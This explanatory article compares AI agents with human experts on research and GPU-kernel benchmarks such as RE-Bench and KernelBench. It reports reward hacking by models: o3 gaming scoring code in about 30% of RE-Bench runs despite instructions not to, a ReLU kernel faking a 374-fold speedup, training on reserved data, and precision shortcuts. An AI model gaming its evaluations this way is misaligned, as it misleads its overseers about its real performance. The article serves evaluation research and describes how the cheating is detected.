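# AI Agents and Human Experts on Optimization Tasks and Open-Ended Machine Learning Research

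## What is compared when an AI agent is set against a human expert?

Much of AI research consists of writing programs, running them and deciding what to try next. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now do the writing and running with little help. Forecasts of superhuman AI depend heavily on how fast AI is taking over AI research, as Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) point out in *TasteVal*, a set of tests of experimental skill. Since 2024, several research groups have given language models and human experts the same research work and compared the results. The work ranges from making existing code faster to answering questions that nobody has answered before. The results depend on the AI system, the task, whose performance the AI is compared with, and how much time or money each side may spend.

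### Agents and scaffolds

A language model by itself takes in text, produces text and stops. An agent is a language model that works in a loop, sometimes for days. It writes code, runs it, reads the output and acts on what it finds. A program around the model, called the scaffold, makes this possible by supplying tools and a memory of earlier steps. The scaffold may also add a procedure, such as producing ten versions of a program and keeping the fastest.

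Many engineers call the scaffold a "harness". Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) uses "scaffolding" for the instructions and tool descriptions that the model works from and "harness" for the loop that runs the model, but "scaffold" commonly covers both. The same model can behave very differently in different scaffolds. A test of an agent therefore tests the model and scaffold together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes, and a poor score can come from either.

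### GPU kernels

A graphics processor, or GPU, is a chip that does many simple calculations at once, and most large AI models train and run on GPUs. A GPU kernel is a small program that performs one operation on a GPU, such as multiplying two matrices. The main program launches the kernel once, and many threads run it in parallel, each on its own piece of the data.

Two kernels can do the same calculation at very different speeds if they move data differently. Modal's *What is a CUDA Kernel?* contains two versions of matrix multiplication. In the simpler one, each thread computes one entry of the result and fetches every number from the GPU's main memory, performing one arithmetic operation per fetch. The GPU can calculate much faster than its main memory can supply numbers, so most of its computing capacity goes unused. The second version first copies 16-by-16 blocks of both matrices into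 a small, fast memory that neighbouring threads share, which allows 16 operations per fetch.

Experts take this kind of rearrangement much further. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) say in *JustGoal* that a high-performance kernel takes them weeks or even months, and a new generation of chips can force a redesign. The finished kernels can usually still be made faster. *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026) reports that even production kernels from the chipmaker NVIDIA run well below the hardware's limit on many input sizes.

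Speeding up a kernel is worthwhile because AI developers run a few kernels an enormous number of times. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), an agent that improves programs by repeated variation and selection, made one matrix-multiplication kernel 23% faster, which cut the training time of the company's Gemini model by 1%. Kernels also affect which research ideas get pursued, since a promising new model design can look slow only because nobody has yet written good kernels for it, while older designs have had years of tuning. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench*, a collection of 250 operations for models to accelerate, was created partly because of this concern. It uses the usual measure, speedup, which is the running time of the reference code divided by the running time of the new code. A kernel that takes 4 milliseconds where the reference takes 10 has a speedup of 2.5.

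### From a fixed score to an open question

Research tasks differ in how much is settled before the work starts. Much is settled in optimization tasks such as kernel work, where working code already exists and the aim is to improve its speed or another measured quantity. Each change can be kept if it improves the measurement and the code still works.

Optimization tasks belong to a wider class of fixed-score tasks, in which a metric set in advance measures success automatically. Some fixed-score tasks are more open-ended than optimization. In a contest to grow the heaviest pumpkin, for example, weight decides the winner, but the grower starts with bare soil and has to choose the seed, the spot and the feeding. A contest to build the best predictive model from raw data is similar.

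Open-ended research tasks are at the far end of the range, where the worker must also decide what to test, what counts as evidence and when to stop. A gardener trying to find out why tomatoes are failing all over a town, for example, has no score to track progress and may never learn that they settled on the wrong cause. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) separate such tasks from those that can be solved by hill-climbing, which means making small changes and keeping whatever raises the score. They argue that an agent cannot use hill-climbing to generate a set of candidate hypotheses or to recognize that an approach has failed and it should start over.

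A fixed score is objective and easy to apply, but an agent can raise it through reward hacking, which means exploiting the scoring instead of doing the intended task. Chen and colleagues cite a kernel that a language model wrote for ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. On the input shapes used in the test, the kernel returned its input unchanged, which produced an apparent 374-fold speedup. Testers now routinely check for reward hacking. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI auditor examine every submission, then confirmed the flagged ones by hand. The most common violation was training on data that the rules reserved for checking.

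### Judgment as a set of decisions

The most open-ended tasks require research judgment, which is the ability to choose questions and experiments, weigh evidence, allocate effort and abandon a failing approach. Nobody can score this judgment directly, but it consists of decisions that leave a record. The first experiments show which hypothesis a worker chose. The record of each test shows what it varied and whether any outcome could have counted against the hypothesis. A careful worker repeats a run before trusting a small gain. Logs show how much of the budget went to each idea, how much remained at the end, and how long a worker stayed with an approach after the evidence had turned against it.

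Jaffe and Sherburn built their tests to separate such decisions from coding skill. The person or model under test only describes experiments. A second agent, the same one in every run, writes the code, runs it on a single GPU and reports the results, so differences in the final score come mainly from how the person or model chooses and interprets experiments. They call the ability they want to measure "research taste". Their definition includes choosing a problem, but the tests don't measure this because the tasks fix the problem in advance.

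The reviewed transcripts show clear differences in habit between the human experts and the AI agent. In the strongest human runs, people first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, and later discarded any single-run improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1, an Anthropic model, rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. It also packed several training runs into one experiment and seldom cancelled one except for a bug, whereas people typically changed one thing at a time. These observations come from reading the transcripts, not from counting how often each habit occurred, but they concern decisions that are not visible in a final score.

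### Three kinds of human baseline

The human baseline is the performance an agent is scored against. The most direct baseline comes from experts doing the same task under the same budget, as in RE-Bench, a set of seven machine learning engineering problems. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts for eight tasks, with at least two per task, and paid them to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. Experts and models then had 40 hours of GPU time to use within a 120-hour period, and the best human attempt on each task became the baseline.

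This arrangement supports the claim that an agent did better or worse than these people under these conditions. It is expensive, so few people take part, and one unusually good or bad recruit can change the result. The best of two or three attempts is also a higher bar than a typical expert would set, though lower than a specialist could reach after months on the problem. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, calls for developers to report details that also matter here: how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited, the conditions they worked under and any differences from the AI's test.

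Past contest entrants are a cheaper source of human results than hired experts. MLE-bench takes 75 competitions from Kaggle, a website for machine learning contests, and compares agents' scores with the human leaderboards. A leaderboard can rank an agent against a much larger and more varied group than two or three hired experts. But it doesn't show how much time or money entrants spent, and it mixes serious competitors with people who tried once and left. A medal-winning score therefore doesn't show that an agent would beat a human medallist who had the same amount of time and the same computer.

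The third kind of baseline is published code or a published paper. Chen and colleagues timed an agent's kernels against libraries that human programmers maintain, and the agent's were faster on 8 of 10 operations. This is strong evidence of practical value, since AI developers use these libraries, but weaker evidence about the programmers' ability. A library has to serve inputs of many shapes, while each agent session in this comparison tuned a kernel for one shape, and nobody asked the programmers to do the same.

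Published work rarely comes with a record of what it cost, but researchers can sometimes estimate it. METR (2026), an organisation that measures the abilities of AI models, interviewed two prolific contributors to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public effort to train a small language model as fast as possible. It estimated from these interviews that each 1% improvement took around 16 hours of human labour, or $2,400, but called the figure highly uncertain.

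Another weakness of old contests and published work is contamination, the presence of a task's answer in a model's training data. An agent trained on the winning solution may only be recalling it. METR could not rule out something close to this for NanoGPT, because OpenAI and Anthropic have not disclosed whether they train on it. Jaffe and Sherburn keep their tasks secret for this reason, and Kirgis and colleagues took their research questions from papers that were not yet public.

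### Attempts, hours and dollars

An agent can try the same task many times from scratch, which a person cannot. Best-of-k is the best result among k independent attempts, and it rises with k even when the agent gets no better. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. An agent that succeeds half the time therefore has a 99.9% chance of at least one success in ten attempts.

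When an agent makes many attempts at a task, the best is easy to choose if a metric scores them, but on an open-ended research task someone has to read every paper. Even with a metric, the top score among many is partly luck. In METR's runs on NanoGPT, two older models, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, appeared to make steady progress, but their final programs showed no improvement over the starting point when METR re-tested them.

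Best-of-k is a legitimate way to use an agent, provided that all k attempts count towards its budget. It is harder to decide what unit to measure the budget in. Allowing an equal number of attempts shows who does better per attempt, but doesn't account for the fact that one attempt may take a person a week and an agent an hour. Allowing equal clock time shows who gets further by a deadline, but an agent with twenty machines can make twenty attempts at once, so the comparison means little unless the hardware is fixed too. Equal cost is closest to the choice a laboratory faces when deciding whom to pay, and it should include the computing used by the experiments. In METR's runs, experiments made up around 70 to 90% of the cost of most attempts.

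Budgets that are equal in one of these units can be very unequal in another. Jaffe and Sherburn gave both sides equal GPU and clock time, and the best model they tested, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, matched the human baseline with less than half the GPU time. It cost an average of $282 per run, against $9,123 for an expert, so equal spending might have widened its lead. In other comparisons, more money is spent on the agent. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, warns that in such cases a system that wins by spending far more on computation has not necessarily found a better research method.

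The result of the comparison depends on how much time and money each side gets, as an invented example shows. A training program takes 100 seconds to run, and the task is to make it faster. Each agent attempt lasts two hours and costs $60, and a typical attempt cuts the running time to 80 seconds. The best of 4 attempts reaches 73 seconds and the best of 20 reaches 68, but the agent keeps finding the same few tricks, so the best of 60 reaches only 67. An expert costs $150 an hour, including computing. She spends most of her first two hours reading code and gets the time down to 96 seconds. She reaches 70 seconds after one eight-hour day and 60 seconds after three.

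| What each side gets | Agent | Expert | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt (the expert's lasts a day) | 80 s | 70 s | Expert |
| Two hours on one machine | 80 s | 96 s | Agent |
| Eight hours on one machine | 73 s | 70 s | Expert |
| $1,200 | 68 s | 70 s | Agent |
| $3,600 | 67 s | 60 s | Expert |

The expert overtakes the agent for good at a budget somewhere between $1,200 and $3,600. METR calls this point the expenditure horizon, and for its own NanoGPT runs estimated it at between zero and $3,000, depending on the model. According to METR, a second run does not double the gain if the agent can find only certain kinds of improvement and the first run has already used them up. In a separate review of such measures, METR (2026) notes that the crossing point disappears once agents are ahead at every budget, and that the useful figure is then how many times more a human would cost for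 the same score.

Rankings among agents also depend on the time allowed. On the scientific programming tasks of *ScienceIDE* (2026), OpenAI's Astra had solved 49.6% after ten minutes and Anthropic's Fable 25.9%, but Fable moved ahead at about 31 minutes. The researchers obtained these figures by truncating one-hour runs after the fact. An agent or a person who knew from the start that they had only ten minutes might have worked differently, so METR recommends telling both sides their budget in advance.

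## How did agents and human experts compare on RE-Bench?

METR released RE-Bench in November 2024 to measure how well AI agents could do the work of the engineers who build AI models. On its seven machine learning tasks, 61 experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each. With two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agents. Those agents used 2024 models, and later models have done much better. In METR's 2026 results, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached the average expert score in almost every run.

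### The seven tasks

METR wanted tasks on which a worker could make some progress early and still have room to improve after eight hours. Neev Parikh of METR says in *Can AIs do AI R&D?*, a Cognitive Revolution interview recorded in December 2024, that the designers also avoided problems with well-known solutions online. They kept the hardware modest too, with no task needing more than six GPUs and one needing none. The table summarises the tasks as described in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025).

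| Task | What the worker has to do | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Optimize a Kernel | Write a GPU kernel that computes running totals over a very long list of numbers | Running time on 100 billion inputs |
| Optimize LLM Foundry | Speed up a script that gives a language model extra training, without changing what the script does | Running time on 1,000 examples |
| Fix Embedding | Repair a language model with a scrambled table of word representations | Error in predicting web text |
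| Scaling Law Experiment | Predict the best size and training length for a model from much smaller training runs | Error of a model with the chosen settings, plus the error of the forecast |
| Restricted Architecture MLM | Build a text-predicting model without division, exponentiation and other common operations | Error in predicting web text |
| Finetune GPT-2 for QA | Turn GPT-2, a small model from 2019, into a good chatbot | How often a judge model prefers its answers to those of two comparison models |
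| Scaffolding for Rust Codecontest | Write prompts and a scaffold that help GPT-3.5 solve contest problems in the programming language Rust | Share of 175 unseen problems solved |

All seven tasks have a fixed score, but some need much more experimentation than others. The kernel and LLM Foundry tasks are plain optimization. The other five depend more on finding out what works. In Fix Embedding, for example, the worker knows that the embedding table is damaged but not how, and has a smaller intact model for comparison. The table's entries have been shuffled among the words, so a worker who discovers this can put them back. Parikh admits that the restricted-architecture task is artificial, because nobody needs to build a language model without division. METR included it to see what people and agents do when the standard tricks are unavailable.

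The Scaling Law Experiment is the closest of the seven tasks to ordinary research. The person or agent has to choose settings for a training run of 5 × 10^17 arithmetic operations but may only experiment with runs of less than 10^16, a fiftieth of that size. They can't check their current score as they work, as they can on most of the tasks, so they have to judge from the small runs whether their forecast is good.

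METR scaled all the results so that each task's starting solution scores 0 and its reference solution scores 1. A raw score s becomes (s − s_start) / (s_reference − s_start). Each task's author wrote the reference solution, usually over several days, so a score of 1 represents more than eight hours of expert work. On the two speed tasks, the raw score is the logarithm of the running time, so equal percentage cuts in time count equally. For example, if the starting code takes 400 seconds and the reference takes 100, a solution that takes 200 seconds scores 0.5 and one that takes 50 seconds scores 1.5.

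Early points are easier to earn than later ones because METR deliberately left some simple improvements to find. An agent that scores 0.5 has therefore done less than half of the difficult work. Experts scored above zero in 82% of their attempts and matched or beat the reference solution in 24%.

### The experts

METR recruited people from its professional network, graduate students from leading programmes, and applicants for its own engineering jobs who had passed earlier rounds. Most attempted one task, which METR matched to their experience. They could search the internet and use AI tools, and Kwa and colleagues note that this may have raised their scores. The human baseline therefore represents skilled engineers working on unfamiliar code with the AI help available in 2024.

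People can probably do better on RE-Bench than METR's human experts did. Parikh told The Cognitive Revolution that the strongest performers generally came from METR's professional network, including engineers with experience at leading AI companies. He expected the best specialists at those companies, or at a chipmaker such as NVIDIA, to do substantially better than METR's recruits. METR had also made only a limited effort to improve the agents' performance, and expected better scaffolds to raise their scores considerably.

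### Why the experts overtook the agents

METR let an agent divide its time budget into separate runs, each starting from scratch, and counted only the best run's score. An eight-hour budget could be one eight-hour run, four two-hour runs or 16 half-hour runs. Splitting the time worked far better than a single long run. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best with half-hour runs in METR's own simple scaffold. OpenAI's o1-preview did best with two-hour runs in AIDE, a scaffold that explores a branching tree of solutions.

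The advantage of short runs largely explains why human experts overtook agents as time budgets grew. According to The Cognitive Revolution's interview with Parikh, agents wrote and tested a first solution within minutes and could have an improvement within a quarter of an hour, but then tended to get stuck retrying the same approach. Some repeatedly ran out of GPU memory, and others never revisited an unfounded assumption. Starting over got an agent out of the loop but erased whatever it had learned, so extra hours mostly produced more first attempts. Parikh did not think the agents' limited memory was the main problem, because they could look up their earlier output in files and almost never did.

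The experts made little progress in their first two hours, much of which they spent understanding the problem and reading about known methods. The agents could also have looked up these methods online but didn't. The reading later helped the experts make larger improvements than agents that were still varying their first idea.

The 32-hour human result combines eight-hour attempts, since no expert worked for 32 hours. METR repeatedly drew four eight-hour attempts at random from those on a task, kept the best of each four, and averaged the results. The human curve therefore shows people making progress on a problem only up to eight hours, after which it shows how much better the best of several people is than a typical one. The experts' twofold lead at 32 hours is for the best of four people, and one person working for 32 hours might have done better or worse.

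*PaperBench* (2025), which tests how well people and agents replicate published AI research, includes longer human attempts. Its participants worked part-time over four weeks, and an agent using OpenAI's o1 ran for 36 hours. The agent led in the early hours, but people outperformed it after 24 hours of work. The participants kept building on their own work, so their later gains cannot come merely from adding more people to the sample. This makes it more likely that the experts' advantage over 2024 models on long tasks was real.

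RE-Bench also suited the strategy of making many attempts. Parikh said this strategy requires that the agent can see how well each attempt did and that failed attempts are easy to undo. Most RE-Bench tasks meet both conditions, but much research work does not.

An eight-hour agent run cost an average of $123 in model fees, while an expert was paid $855 for the same amount of time. One expert's pay would therefore have covered about seven agent runs. These figures exclude the cost of GPUs, and seven agent runs would need seven times as much GPU time as one expert attempt.

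The kernel task was an exception to the experts' lead, as o1-preview wrote a faster kernel than any of them. A METR researcher later wrote an even faster one by combining ideas from the o1-preview and human solutions. METR then studied kernel writing on the much larger KernelBench collection.

### Reward hacking

Agents that can see their score can also try to exploit it. In June 2025, METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* described repeated cheating by OpenAI's o3. METR found cheating in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, a larger set of mostly software tasks, and more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench, or in about 30% of runs. On one RE-Bench task, o3 cheated in every run. METR suggested that o3 cheated more on RE-Bench because it could read the entire scoring program, which made the program easier to bypass and may have prompted the idea. But the RE-Bench tasks may also have been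 harder than those in HCAST, and METR ran them in a different scaffold.

Telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference. METR tried four additional instructions on the LLM Foundry task, with 20 runs for each, and counted how often o3's first response contained a plan to cheat. Most still did, including 14 of 20 when METR presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences. o3 does not seem to have misunderstood the request, since it answered "no" all ten times METR asked whether one of its cheating plans followed the user's intention.

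People taking METR's tests could earn more by scoring higher, but METR knew of only one who had cheated in the way the models did. The comparison is slightly unfair to the models, because people had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and occasionally used them. The difference is still large enough that, if nobody checks the solutions, an agent's lead over experts may come from cheating that the experts chose not to do.

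METR excludes successful cheats from the scores it reports, though it may miss some. For a set of RE-Bench runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it had people inspect the unusually high scores and a second AI model review the transcripts. Each method found cheating that the other missed. Undetected cheats make an agent look better than it is, but excluding detected ones can make its ability hard to judge. Where o3 cheated in every run of a task, METR had no honest attempt to show how well it could do that task.

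### From scores to pass rates

Most later RE-Bench results are pass rates. METR uses them to estimate a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. For this purpose, Kwa and colleagues turned each RE-Bench score into a pass or a fail. The pass mark was the average score of expert attempts lasting seven to nine hours.

Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench*, a compilation of METR's run logs, lists pass rates for 37 models. The rate is about 0.01 for o1-preview, 0.19 for o3, 0.38 for OpenAI's GPT-5, 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.97 for Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex are newer than GPT-5 but have lower rates, at 0.35 and 0.25.

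The pass rate measures how often a model's score reaches the expert average, so GPT-5's pass rate of 0.38 does not mean that it performed at 38% of human level. If the experts average 0.60 on a task, a model that always scores 0.59 has a pass rate of 0 and one that always scores 0.61 has a pass rate of 1, although their solutions are almost equally good. If the experts' own scores were spread evenly around the average, about half of their attempts would fail. A model with a pass rate of 0.5 is therefore roughly level with them, and one at 0.97 is well ahead of a typical expert. It might still lose to the best expert, because the pass rate ignores how far a score lies above the average.

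The pass rates also count every run, whereas METR's 2024 curves used the best of several runs. This partly explains how o1-preview could write a record-breaking kernel and still have a pass rate close to zero. In December 2024, Parikh told The Cognitive Revolution that he would not be very surprised if agents matched people at eight hours during 2025. By these pass rates he was about right, since Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025.

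### Does the gap between tasks survive?

The pass rates in the Stanford compilation do not all seem to cover the same tasks. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its test suite from 170 to 228 tasks and changed or removed some older ones, generally because they were confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored. The new suite contains five of RE-Bench's original seven tasks. In March, METR (2026) published separate results for the four that Opus 4.5 had sometimes failed.

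| Task | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Finetune GPT-2 for QA | 0% | 100% |
| Scaffolding for Rust Codecontest | 25% | 100% |
| Scaling Law Experiment | 25% | 86% |
| Fix Embedding | 50% | 100% |

Opus 4.5 passed every run on the fifth task, so its average over the five tasks is 40%. The compilation's higher figure of 62% probably includes runs on tasks from the older suite. The Opus 4.6 numbers are consistent, since 38 passes in 39 runs, with the single failure on the scaling task, would give a rate of 0.97.

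By elimination, the fifth task must be the kernel, LLM Foundry or restricted-architecture task. If it is one of the two speed tasks, then Opus 4.5 still showed a wide gap, with a perfect record on the speed task and an average of 25% on the four tasks that require more experimentation. Opus 4.6 nearly closed that gap. Its one failure was on the task where the score is hidden. An agent might be expected to struggle there, but one failure is not enough to show a weakness. The revised suite is also poorly suited to testing for the old gap, because it has at most one of the two speed tasks.

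Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) gives results on the original 0-to-1 scale for a different set of five tasks, leaving out the chatbot and Rust tasks because they need internet access. Google DeepMind allowed 32 hours per task, divided into 16 two-hour attempts, and generally counted the best attempt. It used the average on the scaling task, where the agent cannot see its score and so cannot pick its best attempt. Gemini 3 Pro scored roughly twice as high as the earlier Gemini 2.5 models on the scaling and LLM Foundry tasks, and about the same on the other three. Because the gains came on one speed task and one experimental task, while the kernel score barely moved, simply dividing the tasks into making code faster and running experiments does not predict where this model improved.

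Contamination could in principle explain some of Opus 4.6's jump, because all five RE-Bench tasks in METR's suite are public. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR's own simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. METR thinks the scores are legitimate and points out that Opus 4.6 is particularly good at optimization, which METR considers the general focus of RE-Bench tasks. When METR removed all public tasks from its suite, its estimate of the model's time horizon fell from about 12 hours to about 7, almost entirely because of RE-Bench. This means Opus 4.6 did better on RE-Bench than its results on METR's private tasks would suggest.

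RE-Bench now has little room to distinguish newer models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* still uses it but warns that time-horizon estimates above 16 hours are unreliable. Pass rates also cannot show whether experts would still overtake agents with more time, because the pass mark represents a single eight-hour budget. Jaffe and Sherburn ran a more recent test on a different set of tasks and tracked scores against GPU hours used. They found no clear evidence that more GPU hours would put the experts ahead of current models, although the experts' scores varied widely.

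In July 2026 METR noted that most good tests of agents on training algorithms have no human baseline, or have one only at 8 or 40 hours. It also thought agents could plausibly solve many textbook problems well without being able to improve the highly optimized algorithms that leading AI companies use.

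## How well do agents speed up GPU kernels, and how much of the gain is real?

Researchers can use GPU kernels to test METR's suspicion about highly optimized code. Some give agents plain code written in PyTorch, the standard library for building AI models. Such code usually leaves a lot of room for improvement. Others ask agents to beat kernels that specialists spent months on. Agents can speed up plain PyTorch code on most tasks, although many of the largest reported speedups shrank or disappeared when researchers used stronger baselines and new inputs. In 2026 agents also beat the best expert-written kernels for attention, a central operation in language models, but their average lead over the fastest available version was 10% or less.

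### KernelBench and its scores

Each of KernelBench's 250 tasks gives a model working PyTorch code and the dimensions of its inputs, and the model has to write a faster version that produces the same output. Level 1 has 100 single operations, such as matrix multiplication. Level 2 has 100 short sequences of operations, which often run faster after fusion, which combines several operations in one kernel so the GPU doesn't have to write each intermediate result to its main memory and read it back. Level 3 has 50 complete neural networks, such as the image classifier AlexNet. A new version counts as correct if its output matches PyTorch's on five random inputs, allowing for small rounding errors.

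The benchmark's main score is fast_p, which Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab defines as the share of tasks on which the new version is correct and more than p times as fast as PyTorch:

fast_p = (tasks with a correct version and a speedup above p) / (all tasks)

fast_0 is therefore the share of kernels that are correct, whatever their speed. Suppose a model writes correct kernels for three tasks, with speedups over PyTorch of 4, 1.2 and 0.5. Two of the three are faster than PyTorch, so fast_1 is 2/3. Only one is more than twice as fast, so fast_2 is 1/3.

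The value of fast_1 would be the same if the best kernel's speedup were 1.01 instead of 4, so researchers also report an average speedup. They normally use the geometric mean, in which a doubling and a halving of speed cancel out. For the three kernels it is (4 × 1.2 × 0.5)^(1/3), or 1.34. In METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering*, failures count as a speedup of 1, because a user whose new kernel is slow or wrong can keep the old code. This rule changes the 0.5 to 1 and raises the average to 1.69. A third method leaves incorrect kernels out of the average, which can make a model that rarely succeeds look better than it is. If the second and third kernels were incorrect, the average under this method would be 4.

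In the first results, from February 2025, even the best models matched PyTorch on fewer than 20% of tasks when given one attempt per task. DeepSeek's R1 beat PyTorch on 36% of Level 2 tasks but only 2% of Level 3 tasks. Many kernels failed to run or gave wrong answers. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab suspected that the models had been trained on too little code written in CUDA, NVIDIA's system for programming GPUs. CUDA makes up only 0.073% of The Stack, a popular collection of code for training models.

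Taking the best of 100 attempts instead of a single attempt raised DeepSeek-V3's fast_1 on Level 2 from 4% to 37%. But on 34 convolution tasks the model never wrote a correct kernel, even with 100 attempts at each. Letting a model revise its code after seeing its errors and running times raised fast_1 from 12% to 43% on Level 1, from 36% to 72% on Level 2, and from 12% to 18% on Level 3.

### METR's search loop

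METR published its own study the same month. It removed 45 tasks that it considered flawed and added 14 from newer systems such as DeepSeek-V3. Its agent combined repeated attempts with feedback:

1. The agent starts eight attempts at a task in parallel. In each one, the model writes new code in PyTorch, CUDA or Triton, a simpler language for GPU kernels.
2. The scaffold checks the new code's output against the original's and times it.
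3. When an attempt finishes, the scaffold draws a starting point from the original code and all the attempts so far, with odds that depend on their speedups.
4. A new attempt begins from that code. The search ends after 300 attempts, or after 40 for OpenAI's o1, which cost eight times as much.

The fastest correct version then counts as the result. Later attempts in this loop can build on earlier ones, unlike independent attempts. The scaffold can also send the agent back to an older version instead of having it revise the latest one.

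METR took the fastest kernel that GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or o1 produced for each task and measured an average speedup of 1.81x, compared with 1.05x for kernels from the original KernelBench study. METR credits most of the difference to the scaffold and better prompts. A newer model, o3-mini, reached 1.81x by itself. Depending on the model, 69 to 95% of tasks became more than 2% faster. Speedups were still rising after 200 to 300 attempts, so a larger budget would probably have helped.

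The search cost up to $35, compared with around $1 per task in the original study. METR calculated that optimizing with o3-mini pays off for PyTorch code that would otherwise run for more than 27 hours on an H100, a high-end NVIDIA GPU. At a speedup of 1.81, a 27-hour job would finish in about 15 hours, and the 12 hours of GPU time saved would roughly cover the cost of the search. Human engineers often charge thousands of dollars per kernel, so hiring one is worthwhile only for code that will run much longer. An agent could therefore be useful to a small research project even if an engineer would write a better kernel.

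METR did not conclude that agents could do a kernel engineer's job. KernelBench's starting code is naive PyTorch, which is typical of small research groups but not of companies that run AI models at large scale. Every task uses a single GPU, so none involves the communication between GPUs that large models need. Nobody gave the same tasks to human engineers, so we don't know whether an expert would have averaged a speedup of 1.5 or 5, compared with the agents' 1.81. METR also estimated that leading AI companies spend about five engineer-years making each new model architecture run efficiently, or around 100,000 times the resources that METR's agents used.

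METR's agents also produced no kernels as sophisticated or novel as the best human work, such as FlashAttention 2, and they could not adapt FlashAttention 2 to new constraints when METR asked them to. Attention is the operation a language model uses to relate each word in a text to the others. The straightforward method stores a table with an entry for every pair of words, so doubling the length of the text quadruples the size of the table. FlashAttention avoids storing the full table by working through the text in blocks and keeping running totals.

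### Weak baselines and lower precision

A speedup is a ratio, so slow reference code can raise it as a fast kernel can. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) traced much of the apparent gain on KernelBench to a single PyTorch setting. Recent NVIDIA GPUs have special units for matrix multiplication called Tensor Cores. In a mode called TF32, these units can multiply matrices of 32-bit numbers up to eight times as fast by dropping some digits, which hardly affects a neural network's output. One line of code turns this mode on in PyTorch, but KernelBench timed PyTorch without it. A model could therefore get a large speedup by calling NVIDIA's matrix library with TF32 on.

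Zhang and colleagues turned TF32 on for PyTorch. They also tested each kernel on three extra versions of the inputs, with the values tripled, divided by a hundred, or reversed in sign. Reversing the signs exposes shortcuts like the one in the ReLU kernel with the apparent 374-fold speedup, which gave correct results only if no input was negative. With both changes, the average speedup of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the best of seven models, fell from 1.43 to 0.88. On Level 2, where matrix multiplication takes much of the running time, the TF32 setting accounted for almost all of the drop. On Level 1, the extra inputs reduced the average from 1.37 to 1.17, and TF32 reduced it further to 0.90.

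GPT-5.5 beat PyTorch on 53% of tasks, even though its average speedup was 0.88. Zhang and colleagues averaged over all correct kernels, including slow ones. With METR's rule of keeping the old code after a failure, the average would be above 1. The models had only five independent attempts per task and no feedback, so the result is weak evidence about agents that can test and revise their work.

GPT-5.5 did better when Zhang and colleagues switched to BF16, a 16-bit number format. Its average speedup on Level 2 was then 1.63, because it fused operations. PyTorch uses Tensor Cores for BF16 by default, so this gain doesn't come from a missing setting, but the PyTorch baseline still ran each operation separately. Zhang and colleagues expect PyTorch's optional compiler, which fuses operations automatically, to be harder to beat on Levels 2 and 3.

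A kernel can also gain an unfair advantage by lowering its precision. A 16-bit number takes up half as much memory as a 32-bit one, so a GPU can move twice as many in the same time. If the reference code keeps all 32 bits, a kernel that drops to 16 is faster partly because its arithmetic is less exact. Turing, a company that makes training data and benchmarks for AI developers, gives an example in *Introducing KernelQuest* (2026). Agents had to speed up an attention task 1.63-fold without lowering its 32-bit precision. Eleven of 12 runs appeared to succeed, but Turing accepted only one. Seven of the rejected runs had used Tensor Cores, and another had imitated 32-bit arithmetic on 16-bit hardware. One had an apparent speedup of 27.86-fold because it replaced attention with an approximation that failed on other inputs. The accepted kernel was the slowest of the 11, with a 1.70-fold speedup.

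Developers routinely use TF32 and 16-bit numbers, so neither is cheating in itself. The speedup is misleading when only the new kernel uses them, or when the task needs the precision they give up. KernelBench-Verified avoids the first problem by allowing TF32 in both the new kernel and the baseline, and KernelQuest avoids it by forbidding TF32 on 32-bit tasks.

### Misleading inputs and sizes

Some benchmark tasks have answers that barely depend on the input. METR's example is the average of a softmax, a function that turns n numbers into proportions adding up to 1. The average is always 1/n, so a kernel can return that constant without calculating anything. Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, ran an agent on the 200 tasks in KernelBench's first two levels and measured an average speedup of 3.13x. Flaws in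 some tasks had produced false speedups of 50x to 120x, and the average fell to 1.49x after they removed the flawed tasks. The two averages cover different tasks, so the drop shows how much the flawed tasks had inflated the result. It doesn't show how much a legitimate kernel could speed up those tasks.

Very small inputs also distort the measurement. A GPU takes a little time to launch a kernel, however little work the kernel does. Suppose each launch takes 10 microseconds and three operations need 3 microseconds of calculation each. They take 39 microseconds when launched separately and 19 when merged into one kernel, a speedup of about 2, although no calculation has become faster. If the inputs were a thousand times larger, the same merger would save 20 microseconds out of 9,030, or 0.2%. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, a revision of the benchmark, enlarged many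 inputs to reduce this problem. The ReLU task's running time, for instance, rose from 0.013 to 6.97 milliseconds.

A test at only one size can also miss errors. A kernel that works in blocks of 128 numbers may handle 4,096 numbers correctly, since they fill exactly 32 blocks, but mishandle the last four of 4,100. *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) points out that standard benchmarks check correctness at fixed sizes and so cannot catch such bugs. The paper's test varied the sizes and compared each result with a more precise calculation. On a set of 24 kernels, it caught all nine with bugs and passed the other 15.

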